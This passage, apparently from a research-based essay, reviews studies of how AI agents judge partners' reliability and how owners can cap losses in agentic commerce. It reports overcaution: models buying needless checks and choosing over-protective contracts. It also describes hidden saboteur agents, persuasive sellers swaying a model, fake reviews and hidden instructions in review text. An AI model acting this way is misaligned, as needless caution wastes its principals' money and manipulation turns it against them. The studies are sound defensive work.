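1. The player opens an account with a balance of zero.
2. In each round, the player considers every strategy whose worst possible average loss, compared with the guaranteed result, is no more than the balance. From these, it picks the one that should do best against this opponent.
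3. After the round, the player works out how much its strategy would have won on average, assuming the opponent played as well as its visible actions allow. The player adds the difference between this and the guaranteed result to the balance.

The third step doesn't count gains from luck. A player who wins a hand because of good cards has received no gift from the opponent, so the player is not allowed to take a bigger risk next time.

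Jeary and Turrini tested a version of the rule in a simple poker game with six cards and £1 opening bets. The player who moves first is at a disadvantage, and the equilibrium strategy limited that player's average loss to 6.1 pence a hand. Against an opponent that played at random, the equilibrium strategy won 14 pence a hand and the rule won 27. Another opponent played at random for 100 hands and then switched to the most damaging strategy for the remaining 900. Against this opponent, the rule lost 3.5 pence a hand, slightly less than the 4.1 pence the equilibrium strategy lost. A variant that saved up its balance to exploit the opponent near the end did worse than the rule against both opponents.

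#### The same rule in the trust game

In the trust game, an agent that starts with a balance of zero can never send its first dollar, because the partner could keep it. The owner therefore has to give the agent a small starting balance.

Suppose the agent has $10 to spend in each of five rounds and starts with a balance of $2. It always sends its whole balance, up to $10. If the partner returns half of the tripled money, the agent makes 50 cents on each dollar and sends $2, $3, $4.50, $6.75 and $10, gaining about $13 in total. If the partner keeps everything in any round, the agent loses that stake and stops, at most $2 worse off than if it had refused from the start. The earlier agent that raised its stakes on a fixed schedule gained $15 from the same honest partner but could lose $3, or $10 when its last stake was $20.

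Ganzfried and Sandholm's proofs cover only zero-sum games, and the trust game isn't zero-sum. The $2 limit still holds, because no stake is ever larger than the starting balance plus the profit so far.

The rule limits the agent's loss but does not protect its profit. The agent's largest stake comes in the last round, when the partner has the least reason to be honest. An owner who wants to keep some of the winnings can let the agent risk only half of them. The limit also applies to each partner separately, so a cheat with 50 accounts could take $2 through each. The agent needs a second limit on what it risks with all newcomers combined.

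#### How much a small loss can buy

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that in some games a player can win a great deal while risking only a small, fixed loss. The method mostly plays a safe strategy and gives a small weight to a second strategy that learns from results. It doubles that weight whenever the safe strategy seems to be missing out on too much. In a fair zero-sum game where a player can lose at most 1 unit per round, the player's expected loss over the whole match is at most 1 unit, however long the match is. Against an opponent who keeps making the same mistake, the player's winnings can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

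The proof requires the safe strategy to use every action some of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time is safe and also lets the player learn how each move does. In the trust game, the safe strategy is to send nothing, so the proof does not apply, and an agent that follows this strategy learns nothing about its partner. An agent that strictly limits its losses will therefore give up on some partners that would have treated it well later.

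#### Limiting the action instead of the estimate

How well a loss limit protects an agent depends on where the agent applies it. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), a poker agent tests each complete strategy before playing it, whereas many methods use a model of the opponent to choose a strategy and rely on that strategy being safe. The poker agent calculates how much the best possible opponent could win against the strategy and discards it if that amount exceeds a fixed budget. A wrong model of the opponent can then reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't push the expected loss above the budget.

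In a small poker game called Leduc hold'em, every strategy the agent played stayed within the budget. A simpler method that used the same estimates but switched at random between a safe strategy and an aggressive one exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. Caution also gave up less of the possible gain than one might expect. Against one flawed opponent, a compromise strategy captured 46 percent of that gain with only 6 percent of the exploitability.

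A purchasing agent can't do this exact calculation because nobody can list every trick a translation agent might try. A cap on payments achieves something similar. If the agent's payment software blocks advance payments of more than $50 to a new partner, the cap holds even when a persuasive message has convinced the model that the partner is perfectly reliable. Damer and Gini propose a more flexible method for games where both sides can gain. Their agent weighs its confidence in a prediction of the other player against a safety margin that sets how much risk it will tolerate.

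### Whether an agent should be averse to betrayal

A betrayal-averse agent treats a betrayal as worse than an accident that costs the same, and none of these rules does.

The case against betrayal aversion is that it makes the agent turn down good deals. In the invented test results, where betrayal counted as an extra loss of 0.21 times the difference between the good and bad outcomes (b = 0.21), the threshold for the translation rose from 33 to 45 percent. For the packaging, it would rise only from 95.2 to 96.1 percent, and few suppliers are likely to fall in that range. The most the agent can give up on a single deal is g × b/(1 + b), or about 17 percent of the possible gain. That is $69 for the translation and 87 cents for the packaging.

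Betrayal aversion is only the caution left after the agent lowers its estimate of a partner that cheated and the owner includes any extra harm from fraud in l.

#### Deterring partners that learn

The case for betrayal aversion is stronger when partners can learn how the agent chooses. An agent that accepts any translator above the one-third threshold gives translators a reason to deliver good work only slightly more than a third of the time. A translator that does so 34 percent of the time still gets the job, and the shop makes an average of only $4. If the agent insists on 45 percent and translators adjust, the average rises to $70. At 90 percent it is $340, provided translators can still earn enough to want the work.

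The best demand can therefore be far above the break-even point, and a b of 0.21 would be much too small. But this holds only if the demand changes how translators behave. Refusing a translator that delivers 80 percent of the time gives up an average of $280, which is a pure loss if the translator never learns why it lost the job or cannot improve.

The human trustees in Aimone and Houser's experiments were less willing to betray someone who would find out. A program designed to make money lacks that reluctance, but losing business may change its behavior. A bad public rating would probably change it more, because it can drive away other customers too. Chu and Huang cite evidence that intrusive oversight can make a partner work less hard, so strict demands can backfire.

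The owner could deter betrayal without making the agent averse to it, by instructing the agent to stop dealing with a partner after a proven betrayal, even if the next deal looks profitable. Partners can learn an explicit rule more easily than a vague reluctance, and the owner can remove the rule for partners that never change their behaviour.

#### Guarding against overconfidence

Betrayal aversion can also protect an agent whose estimates are too high. Suppose 20 suppliers each deliver 80 percent of the time and have each received eight orders. There is about a 97 percent chance that at least one has a perfect record. An agent that initially treats every level of reliability as equally likely, then picks the supplier with the best record, will estimate that supplier's reliability at 0.90. On a deal with a gain of $20 and a loss of $100, it expects to make $8 but will lose an average of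 $4. Raising its threshold for trust by seven percentage points would make it decline the deal.

A better solution would be to start from what is typical of all suppliers, which would also correct estimates that are too low. The same mistake could happen with 20 machines that sometimes break down, so it justifies caution about every estimate, not only those that involve a partner's choice.

Partners deserve extra caution when they can influence the evidence. Suppose an agent estimates a 90 percent chance of success both for a deal with a supplier and for a bet on a pack of cards. It may be right to demand better odds from the supplier, because the supplier could have built a false record, which makes that estimate more likely to be too high. This reason doesn't apply if the agent knows that both chances are exactly 90 percent, as in the tests of betrayal aversion. Demanding better odds from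 a partner in such a test only hurts the agent, unless it also deters future partners from betrayal.

An owner who can correct the estimates, cap the stakes and set a rule for proven betrayals has little need for a general aversion to betrayal. A language model that makes all of these judgements at once, from whatever is in its prompt, may not keep them separate. In that case, a small aversion could be a reasonable safeguard in deals like the packaging one, where the aversion costs at most 87 cents and misjudging a single supplier can cost $100.

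## Whether models act on what they know about a partner

An agent that trusts a partner too much may have misjudged the partner, or it may have judged the partner correctly but failed to act on that judgment. Suppose the purchasing agent correctly estimates that the packaging supplier has a 90 percent chance of delivering, but pays the $100 in advance even though the deal only makes sense above 95.2 percent. A better estimate would not prevent this mistake. Researchers can't tell the two kinds of mistake apart just from how much a model sends in the trust game or how often it checks a teammate in Chen's escape game. Three studies from 2026 separate them, either by measuring what a model knows about its partners or by giving it the information it needs.

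### Decisions with a known best answer

Chu and Huang tested seven models on 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about an imperfect partner. The prompt gives all the rules, including how often each kind of partner succeeds and the penalty for each failure, so a program can work out the best action at every point.

In one scenario, a model needs three jobs done in order: a small job of type X, a job of type Y, and a large job of type X. For each type, there is a 70 percent chance that the partner is good at it. The partner succeeds 90 percent of the time if it is good at the type and 30 percent of the time if it is bad. The model can delegate each job to the partner for free or pay for a backup that always works, but if it uses the backup, it learns nothing about the partner. After the first job, there is a 40 percent chance that a software change resets the partner's ability at X, making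 it good or bad with equal probability.

Suppose the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. On the last job, a failure costs 12 and the backup costs 3.5. The model should reason as follows:

1. The success raises the chance that the partner is good at X from 70 to 87.5 percent.
2. The possible software change lowers it to 72.5 percent (0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5).
3. The last job will therefore succeed 73.5 percent of the time (0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.3).
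4. Delegating costs 12 × 0.265 on average, or 3.18, which is less than 3.5.

If the first job fails, the same steps give an average cost of 5.88, and the model should buy the backup. The result of the Y job should not affect this choice, even though it is more recent.

Chu and Huang also showed each model 36 pairs of situations that differed in the partner's record or in the rules. The best decision differed between the two situations in 31 pairs and was the same in the other five. The third column of the table gives the number of pairs in which a model changed or kept its decision as it should have. The last column gives the number of those pairs in which both decisions were also the best available.

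| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions best | Changed or kept its decision correctly (of 36) | Both decisions best (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 36 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 33 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 36 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 35 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 32 | 29 |

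The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen understate how well the models decided, because the scoring program ended a scenario and counted it as a failure whenever it could not read an answer. This happened in at least 41 of DeepSeek's 72 failed scenarios and at least 49 of Qwen's 141.

#### Too much protection

Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek responded to the evidence correctly in every pair, but some of their decisions were still wrong. A test that checked only how they responded to the evidence would miss these errors. In one pair, a partner has done a job under a default contract. The model can keep that contract, switch to a more expensive performance contract that may encourage extra effort, or choose one that guarantees the work. The default contract is best if the partner's work passed its quality check, and the performance contract is best if it failed.

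Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and the guarantee after the failure. They were right to be more cautious after the failure, but both choices were one step too cautious. A risk-averse model would choose this way, although the task was to keep the average cost as low as possible. Every model except Sol reacted in the right direction in this pair but still got at least one of the two choices wrong.

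#### Needless checks and free evidence

A check was worth buying in 42 of the 74 scenarios where the model could check one of two partners before a possible replacement. In another 15 scenarios, the best first action cost slightly more than the alternative but revealed more about a partner through the work itself.

| Model | Bought a needless check (of 32) | Skipped a useful check (of 42) | Chose to learn from the work (of 15) |
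|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 | 1 |

All the models except Sol paid 0.30 for the check that reduced later costs by only 0.046. In the 17 scenarios where no check could reduce later costs, Sonnet bought one 15 times and Gemini 12 times. Of the 108 needless checks that the seven models bought, 107 were of the partner that was certain to stay. Information about that partner lasts longer, which may be why the models bought it.

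These mistakes can add little to the expected cost. The 0.30 check raised its scenario's expected cost by about 2.5 percent, from 10.01 to 10.26. Failing to learn from ordinary work can cost more. In the scenario with two route advisers, Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes, which cost an extra 0.60 over the three decisions.

Seven of the 15 learning scenarios had a counterpart in which the model could get early feedback only by buying an audit. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven audit versions and in none of the originals. Chu and Huang conclude that Sonnet readily pays for explicit checks but overlooks what it could learn by dividing up the work differently. Their claim about dividing up the work is well supported, but their claim about checks may give Sonnet too much credit, because a model that buys almost every check on offer will be right whenever a check is worthwhile.

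Models also helped the wrong part of a project. In an assembly task, help could raise the success rate from 55 to 77.5 percent for compatibility or, at the same price, from 69 to 84.75 percent for timing. Sonnet chose compatibility, where the improvement was larger. But timing mattered more to the later jobs, and helping with it would have reduced the expected total cost from 14.31 to 12.39.

#### Giving models the right probabilities

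If these models made poor decisions only because they were bad at working out the odds, giving them the odds should fix those decisions. Chu and Huang tried this in 24 scenarios. In the software example, the prompt for the last job would include the 72.5 percent chance that the partner is good at X, but neither the cost of each action nor a recommendation.

With the probabilities, Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. Sol made no mistakes without the probabilities and one with them. In the 396 decisions where a model gave a readable answer both with and without the probabilities after the same history, the seven models corrected 18 mistakes and made 10 new ones. Qwen appeared to gain the most, from 12 perfect scenarios to 20, but much of that gain came from a larger number of readable answers.

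Chu and Huang ran each version only once, so some decisions might have changed anyway. The errors that disappeared suggest that poor estimates were part of the problem. The new errors show that a model can have the correct probabilities and still choose badly.

The partners in these scenarios are mostly unreliable rather than hostile. They fail at rates set by the rules, and they do not wait until the model trusts them to take advantage of it. The models also received rules that a purchasing agent would have to work out for itself. Sol's result therefore shows that a strong model can make good decisions when it has complete information about a partner, which is easier than dealing with a stranger.

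### A saboteur in the negotiations

Sarker and colleagues studied a partner that really is hostile. Five parties negotiate over a project, such as a network of local delivery hubs, by settling five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a private payoff if no deal passes. The parties take turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds, and a deal passes if four of the five accept it.

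One party, the saboteur, secretly wants every negotiation to fail, but has a cover story and plausible public demands. Each negotiation has at least seven deals that would leave all four honest parties better off than no deal, and those four can pass one without the saboteur's agreement. Some of the honest parties are hard bargainers, prompted to reject barely acceptable offers.

The same five parties negotiate 20 times. At the end of each negotiation, every honest agent reads the public record and gives each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. It carries only these scores into the next negotiation, so the researchers can compare what it knows with how it votes.

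#### Three ways to score trust

The researchers compared three methods:

- **Beta reputation:** The model counts good and bad observations, such as a kept commitment or an unexplained reversal, and a program applies Jøsang and Ismail's rule.
- **Rubric:** The model calculates five measures, including how often a party's vote sank a deal that would otherwise have passed and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. It then decides how much weight to give each.
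- **Free-form:** The model chooses its own criteria.

In the last two methods, the new score is 70 percent of the old one plus 30 percent of the latest assessment. For example, if an agent's score for the saboteur starts at 0.5 and the agent gives the saboteur 0.2 for the first negotiation, the score falls to 0.41.

The researchers counted a detection whenever an honest agent scored the saboteur lower than every other party. Random guessing would achieve this about a quarter of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with free-form scoring, at about 98 percent, and worst with the rubric, at about 75 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast did best with the rubric, at about 96 percent, and detected the saboteur between 75 and 89 percent of the time with free-form scoring. Beta reputation worked reliably for both models, at 90 to 95 percent. These averages come from the version with two hard bargainers.

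A high detection rate means the ranking is right, but the scores can still be poor. Under beta reputation, the saboteur usually kept a score between 0.42 and 0.51, about what a stranger gets, while honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The agents reported many good observations about honest parties but few bad ones about the saboteur. Under free-form scoring, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from Grok's other honest agents, apparently because they took the saboteur's constant rejections as a sign that it was consistent and therefore reliable.

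#### Scores with and without instructions

The table shows how often the parties reached a deal. The scores in the second and third rows are free-form.

| What the honest agents received | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Scores only | 46.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
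| Scores and instructions | 53.5% | 68.5% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Instructions, all scores fixed at 0.5 | 36.5% | 49.0% | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Instructions, random scores | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |

Scores alone did not significantly raise agreement for either model under any of the three methods. Scores with added instructions raised Grok's agreement rate by 9 to 23 points compared with no scores. The instructions explained that an acceptable offer from a trusted party is probably close to the best available, and that a deal can survive only one rejection, which a party that always blocks may already have used.

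The instructions might have worked simply by encouraging agents to settle, whatever the scores were. To test this, Sarker and colleagues gave agents the same instructions but fixed every score at 0.5. In a second test, they replaced the scores with random numbers unrelated to the parties' behaviour. Neither version produced a significant improvement over having no scores.

The controls also suggest that not all of Grok's 23-point gain came from knowing whom to trust. With one hard bargainer, Grok reached agreement 10 points more often when given random scores than when given none, though that difference could be chance. The gain from real scores over random ones was 13 points, which is a more cautious estimate of the effect of knowing whom to trust.

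#### Measuring the unused knowledge

The researchers call the value that agents fail to get from their scores the trust–agreement gap:

gap = best agreement rate the model could reach with the same scores − its actual agreement rate

If an instruction improves on the actual rate, the gap between that rate and the best possible one is at least as large as the improvement. The full gap can't be measured because nobody can try every possible instruction. The researchers gave new copies of Grok's agents the instructions, along with scores that the same agents had formed without instructions. In the version with one hard bargainer, agreement under beta reputation rose from 35.5 to 66 percent, so the gap was at least 30.5 percentage points.

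About 10 of those points only offset harm that the scores had apparently done, since Grok reached agreement 45.5 percent of the time without scores. Even so, the replay shows that the instructions helped mainly by changing how Grok used its scores. Across the three methods, the instructions added an average of 25 points when agents used the old scores and 25.8 points when agents also formed their own scores under the instructions. With two hard bargainers, the gains with the old scores were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

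Another test suggests the same thing. Grok's agents detected the saboteur 14 points more often when they began with a low trust score of 0.1 for everyone than when they began with 0.9. The agreement rate did not clearly change.

#### Why Gemini gained less than Grok

Gemini identified the saboteur at least as well as Grok did with free-form scoring, but gained much less from the instructions. The most common problem was that an honest party would propose a deal that suited every honest party, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur would reject it. This happened in about 90 percent of Gemini's failed negotiations with two hard bargainers, compared with at most 48 percent of Grok's.

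In the first negotiation, for example, a delivery company called SkyDrop gets 62 points if the parties fail to agree. If SkyDrop rejects a deal worth 77 because it hopes for 90, and the saboteur was always going to vote no, SkyDrop's vote defeats the deal and it may well finish with 62. The hard bargainer in this position had usually identified the saboteur, but in its private reasoning it recognised in only 0.8 percent of cases that its own vote was decisive.

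Gemini's agents ignored or set aside their trust scores in 74 to 94 percent of these decisive rejections, compared with 10 to 16 percent for Grok's. One Gemini agent reasoned that its high trust in the city's transport department "does not mean that I need to accept this proposal". The instructions made Grok much more willing to accept offers from parties it trusted than from parties it did not, but hardly changed how Gemini voted.

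This may reflect obedience to the prompt more than a failure to use knowledge. The hard bargainers' prompts told them to ignore pressure and reject offers that were merely acceptable. Some of Gemini's explanations cited that role, so it may have given the role more weight than the advice about trust. An owner who tells an agent to bargain hard could unintentionally cause the same problem.

Sarker and colleagues measured the gap only for Grok. Gemini's agreement rate with scores and instructions did not differ significantly from its rate with scores alone under any of the three methods. This result reveals no gap, but it doesn't show that Gemini made full use of its scores. The other model configurations were less suitable for the test. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement about 95 percent of the time without trust scores, so their rates had little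 room to rise. With reasoning turned off, Grok and GPT-5.4 Mini often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal, so a high agreement rate would not have meant much.

### Finding the reliable adviser

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the simpler decision of whose answer to believe. A model receives a difficult multiple-choice question and four other agents' answers to it. It also sees how those agents answered five earlier questions, but not which answers were correct. In the harder version, one agent is always right and the other three are always wrong, but all four can argue persuasively.

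#### How well models identify it

The researchers asked each model to name the most reliable agent from its history. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the five models tested were right 87 to 99 percent of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, their results varied more. The last column shows how often a model answered the new question correctly after naming the right agent. In this version, the other agents gave answers without reasons.

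| Model | Named the reliable agent, GPQA | Then answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 85% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 52.5% | 67% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 40.0% | 75% |

Random guessing would find the reliable agent 25 percent of the time. The two small Qwen models were often wrong even after training, probably because the history does not show which of the earlier science answers were correct. A model that cannot judge those answers itself has little basis for deciding which agent is reliable.

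The reliable agent was always right, so any model that named it and copied its answer would have scored 100 percent in the last column. Only Gemini did, and the other models sometimes chose a wrong answer over the one given by the agent they had just called the most trustworthy. There were only 40 test questions, so small differences between models mean little.

#### What training changed

Before building their method, Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, with about three billion parameters each, to answer questions with the help of one reliable and one unreliable agent. The training rewarded only correct final answers. They then made the reliable agent wrong and the unreliable agent right on the final question. A model that relied on the agents' histories should have done much worse.

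When the agents explained their reasoning, accuracy changed little. One model's accuracy on maths problems, for example, fell only from 86.5 to 81.1 percent. The models had learned to choose between the two answers and had mostly ignored which agent gave which. They were not thinking independently either, since that model's accuracy fell to 48.7 percent when both agents were wrong.

To address this, the researchers split the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes an assessment of each agent. It then sees the new question, the agents' answers and its own assessment, but not the history. Because it has to judge the agents before it sees their latest answers, it can't just trust whichever one sounds best.

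The researchers then trained models with a separate reward for naming the reliable agent. When the agents gave only their answers, one small model trained this way reached 81 percent accuracy in maths and 89 percent in coding, compared with 73 and 76 percent after ordinary single-step training. Adding the same reward to single-step training lowered accuracy, because the model could earn the reward by naming whichever agent seemed right on the current question.

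Separating the steps often helped without any training. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 84 to 98 percent on MMLU-Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro from 90 to 100 percent on GPQA. Qwen 3-4B scored 84 percent on MMLU-Pro before training and 82 percent after. Training made more difference on the harder questions, where it raised Qwen 3-8B from 35 to 50 percent, slightly below the 52.5 percent it scored after training to answer alone.

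#### The danger of acting on trust

Models that act fully on their trust are also the easiest to betray. Zhou and colleagues repeated the switch with the two-step method, again making the agent with the perfect record give a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5 to 35 percent on GPQA, well below the 90 percent it scored alone. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85 to 75 percent. Its reluctance to follow the agent it trusted had made it miss some correct answers in the ordinary test, but the same reluctance made it less vulnerable to the switch.

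How much a model should defer to a partner therefore depends on whether the partner might build a good record in order to exploit it. Having the model work out its own answer before it considers the others' answers is a partial remedy. When all four agents were wrong, this raised Gemini's accuracy from 35 to 55 percent, still far below its accuracy when working alone.

### Where the failure lies

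Researchers can also look for this failure in a model's internal activity. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games against opponents that chose between two actions at fixed rates. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate those rates from the model's internal activity. The best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

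The probe shows that the information was available inside the model, but not that the model believed it. A similar tool that used only the list of past moves did almost as well. The prompt also asked for a single letter and no explanation, so the models may have had little chance to reason about what they had observed. Sobotka and colleagues then put the estimates into the prompt, which changed the models' choices but did not reliably increase their earnings. Chu and Huang also got mixed results when they supplied exact probabilities. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) likewise attributes some failures in simple grid worlds to how models use information they already have.

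The evidence suggests that one small reasoning model misjudged its partner instead. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played the prisoner's dilemma against five scripted partners. The researchers interrupted its reasoning after every sentence to ask who it thought its partner was and what it would do. Its choice usually followed from its view of the partner, but against tit for tat, that view was wrong in almost half of the rounds. After several rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat looks the same as a partner that always defects, so the model kept retaliating when an offer to cooperate would have ended the conflict.

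In 94.6 percent of the rounds that ended with the wrong view of tit for tat, the model had reached the right one earlier and abandoned it. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and the two partners could have produced identical records, so this failure is less serious than it seems. An agent in this position needs to try cooperating once to find out which partner it has. Sonnet and Haiku missed this kind of learning from ordinary work.

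Small models thus often misread the evidence about a partner, especially when they know too little about the subject to tell good work from bad. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash more often read the evidence correctly and then choose badly. GPT-5.6 Sol has almost closed this gap between knowing and acting for unreliable partners whose rules it knows. Capability doesn't fully explain the differences, since GPT-6 Luna did worse than Sol, and Gemini 3 Flash followed its trusted adviser so faithfully that one wrong answer could make it fail. Grok 4.1 Fast seems to be the only model whose gap has been measured with a hidden saboteur, and it is well behind the leading models of late 2026. It is quite possible that the newest models would do much better, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

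## Setting trust for agents that deal with strangers' agents

A model can identify a partner as unreliable and still pay it, so an owner shouldn't leave the most important limits to the model's judgement. The owner can build many of them into the payment software and the terms of the deal before the agent interacts with a partner.

### Decide what a partner may cost

The owner first needs to choose the most it would accept losing to one unknown partner, and to all unknown partners together.

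New payment standards could help enforce these limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a user's permission in signed documents called mandates. An open mandate sets the budget and the conditions of purchase before the agent has found a seller, according to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards. Once the agent has settled on a purchase, a closed mandate authorises that exact checkout and amount. A persuasive seller might change the model's decision, but it can't alter the signed budget without leaving evidence. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, lets banks and merchants check what the user approved. The FIDO Alliance says its members are now developing both into shared standards.

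A limit on total spending is harder to enforce when several payment companies are involved, because it's possible that none of them sees the running total. EMVCo (2026), which manages the specifications for chip cards, released a draft framework in September that includes a shared record for recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) stresses that the draft is not a final set of rules. For now, the owner should track total spending in its own software.

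### Insurance or a bonus

The terms of a deal can make betrayal less harmful or less likely. *Improving Outcomes in the Trust Game* (Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches with 606 students in Oman, the United States and Vietnam. Each player got $10, or the local equivalent, if the trustor refused to trust. Trusting gave each player $15 if the trustee was honest, but otherwise left the trustor with $5 and the trustee with $25.

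Before deciding, trustors could add $5 to one of the payoffs, and the trustee saw the change. They could insure themselves by adding it to what they would receive if betrayed, raising that payoff to $10. Or they could offer a bonus by adding it to the trustee's payoff for honesty, although betrayal still paid the trustee $5 more than honesty.

Of the trustors who chose one of these options, 68 percent took the insurance. Trustees were honest 46 percent of the time with a bonus but only 14 percent with insurance. Trustors still earned more with insurance, averaging about $10.70. With the bonus they averaged about $9.60, less than they would have earned by refusing. The bonus would have matched the insurance only if it had made about 57 percent of trustees honest.

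At these rates of honesty, the bonus is still the better choice for a betrayal-averse trustor who finds betrayal at least as bad as losing another $3.70. A purchasing agent that cares only about money should take the insurance.

The bonus seems to have worked by changing the trustee's payoff rather than by inspiring gratitude. When a random draw assigned the bonus, 48 percent of trustees were honest, about the same as when the trustor chose it. This result is encouraging for dealings with software, which may respond to payments but not to kind gestures.

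Commercial arrangements can combine the two approaches:

- **Refund guarantee:** This is insurance. As in the experiment, the cheat keeps its gain unless the guarantor recovers the money.
- **Escrow:** An intermediary holds the payment until the seller delivers. This protects the buyer and also removes the seller's gain from taking the money and sending nothing.
- **Staged payment:** The buyer risks only one instalment at a time, and the prospect of the next gives the seller a reason to deliver.
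- **Extra payment for good work:** This is a bonus, and it does nothing to reduce the buyer's loss if the seller cheats.

Escrow is only as reliable as the party that decides whether the seller has delivered. ERC-8183, a 2026 proposal for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain, gives this decision to an evaluator. If the seller controls the evaluator, the buyer has no protection.

### Find out whether the partner can start again

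A good record deters cheating only if the partner would lose something valuable by abandoning it. The packaging supplier made $15 on each order and could steal $100. With ten orders to come, it did better by staying honest, because cheating would have cost it $150 in profit. But if it can open a new account and miss only four orders while it rebuilds its reputation, cheating costs it $60 and it comes out $40 ahead. Requiring a $50 deposit that it would forfeit by cheating makes honesty the better choice again.

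*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this choice mathematically. A better record attracts more business, which gives the partner more to lose by cheating but also more money to steal at once. Deposits reduce the temptation to cheat, but they tie up honest sellers' money and can weaken their incentive to invest in quality.

Some proposed identity systems make it very easy for an agent to start again under a new identity. In *The Agent Economy* (2026), a blockchain-based design, an agent can create its own identity when it starts up and begin trading immediately. The design also includes permanent, signed records of misbehaviour, but these are of little use if the agent can abandon the identity they describe. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum registry of agents and their reviews, gives each agent a lasting identifier, but Gatta and colleagues point out that it doesn't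 necessarily connect that identifier to an accountable person or company.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests disposable identities for agents that do one temporary task and persistent ones for agents that handle valuable work. A marketplace could sign a credential for each successful sale, which the seller would show to future buyers. A buyer's agent could verify the signature, but would still have to decide whether to trust the marketplace. The paper also discusses credentials that prove a unique human is behind an account, which would make it harder for one person to create hundreds of fake accounts. It does not test these design proposals with real buyers and sellers.

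Payment companies are working on identity too. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun to develop common standards for recognising trusted agents, though each will keep its own risk controls. The announcement concerns agents that make purchases, but those agents also need to know who is selling. Even if the seller's identity is verified, the buyer learns only whom to pursue if something goes wrong, not whether the seller is reliable.

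A single system is unlikely to handle identity, payment, reputation and disputes soon. *TessIndex* (2026), another proposed identity system, responds to the lack of shared infrastructure connecting these functions across organisations. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes Visa and Mastercard as competing to control the authorisation rules for business purchases.

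### Set the starting level of trust

An agent can base its initial trust in a partner on the partner's record if the partner would lose a lot by abandoning that record and the record covers the same kind of work. Otherwise, the agent should start from the success rate of newcomers in that marketplace. It shouldn't rely on the model's first impression, which can depend on how someone has described the partner.

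Reports from other buyers can give an agent evidence it doesn't have. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with eight models in a game where a donor can give up a small amount so that another agent gains a larger one. No two agents met twice, so none could return a favour directly. In one version, the recipient posted a public message about the donor after each decision, in one of five tones expressing different degrees of approval or criticism.

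The researchers classed four models as reasoning models and GPT-4o mini as a chat model. When the game had no fixed end, the reasoning models never cooperated without gossip, but cooperated between 69 and 100 percent of the time with it. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rose from 36 to 99 percent with gossip. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to cooperate even with gossip, as the textbook argument predicts.

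The researchers then added an agent that never cooperated. The others helped it less and less as reports of its behaviour spread. In another test, two agents praised each other, falsely criticised everyone else and never cooperated. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, partly because they could compare the gossip with their own experience.

A purchasing agent might handle fake reviews less well. A new buyer has little experience of its own to compare with the reviews, and a seller with 50 fake accounts could easily outnumber the honest reviewers. The agent should therefore give little weight to reviewers who can't prove that they bought something.

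Reducing reviews to a simple score can lose useful information. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a one or a zero, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even when told, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. But free text can contain hidden instructions, so the part of the system that reads reviews should not be able to make payments.

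### Keep trust separate from access

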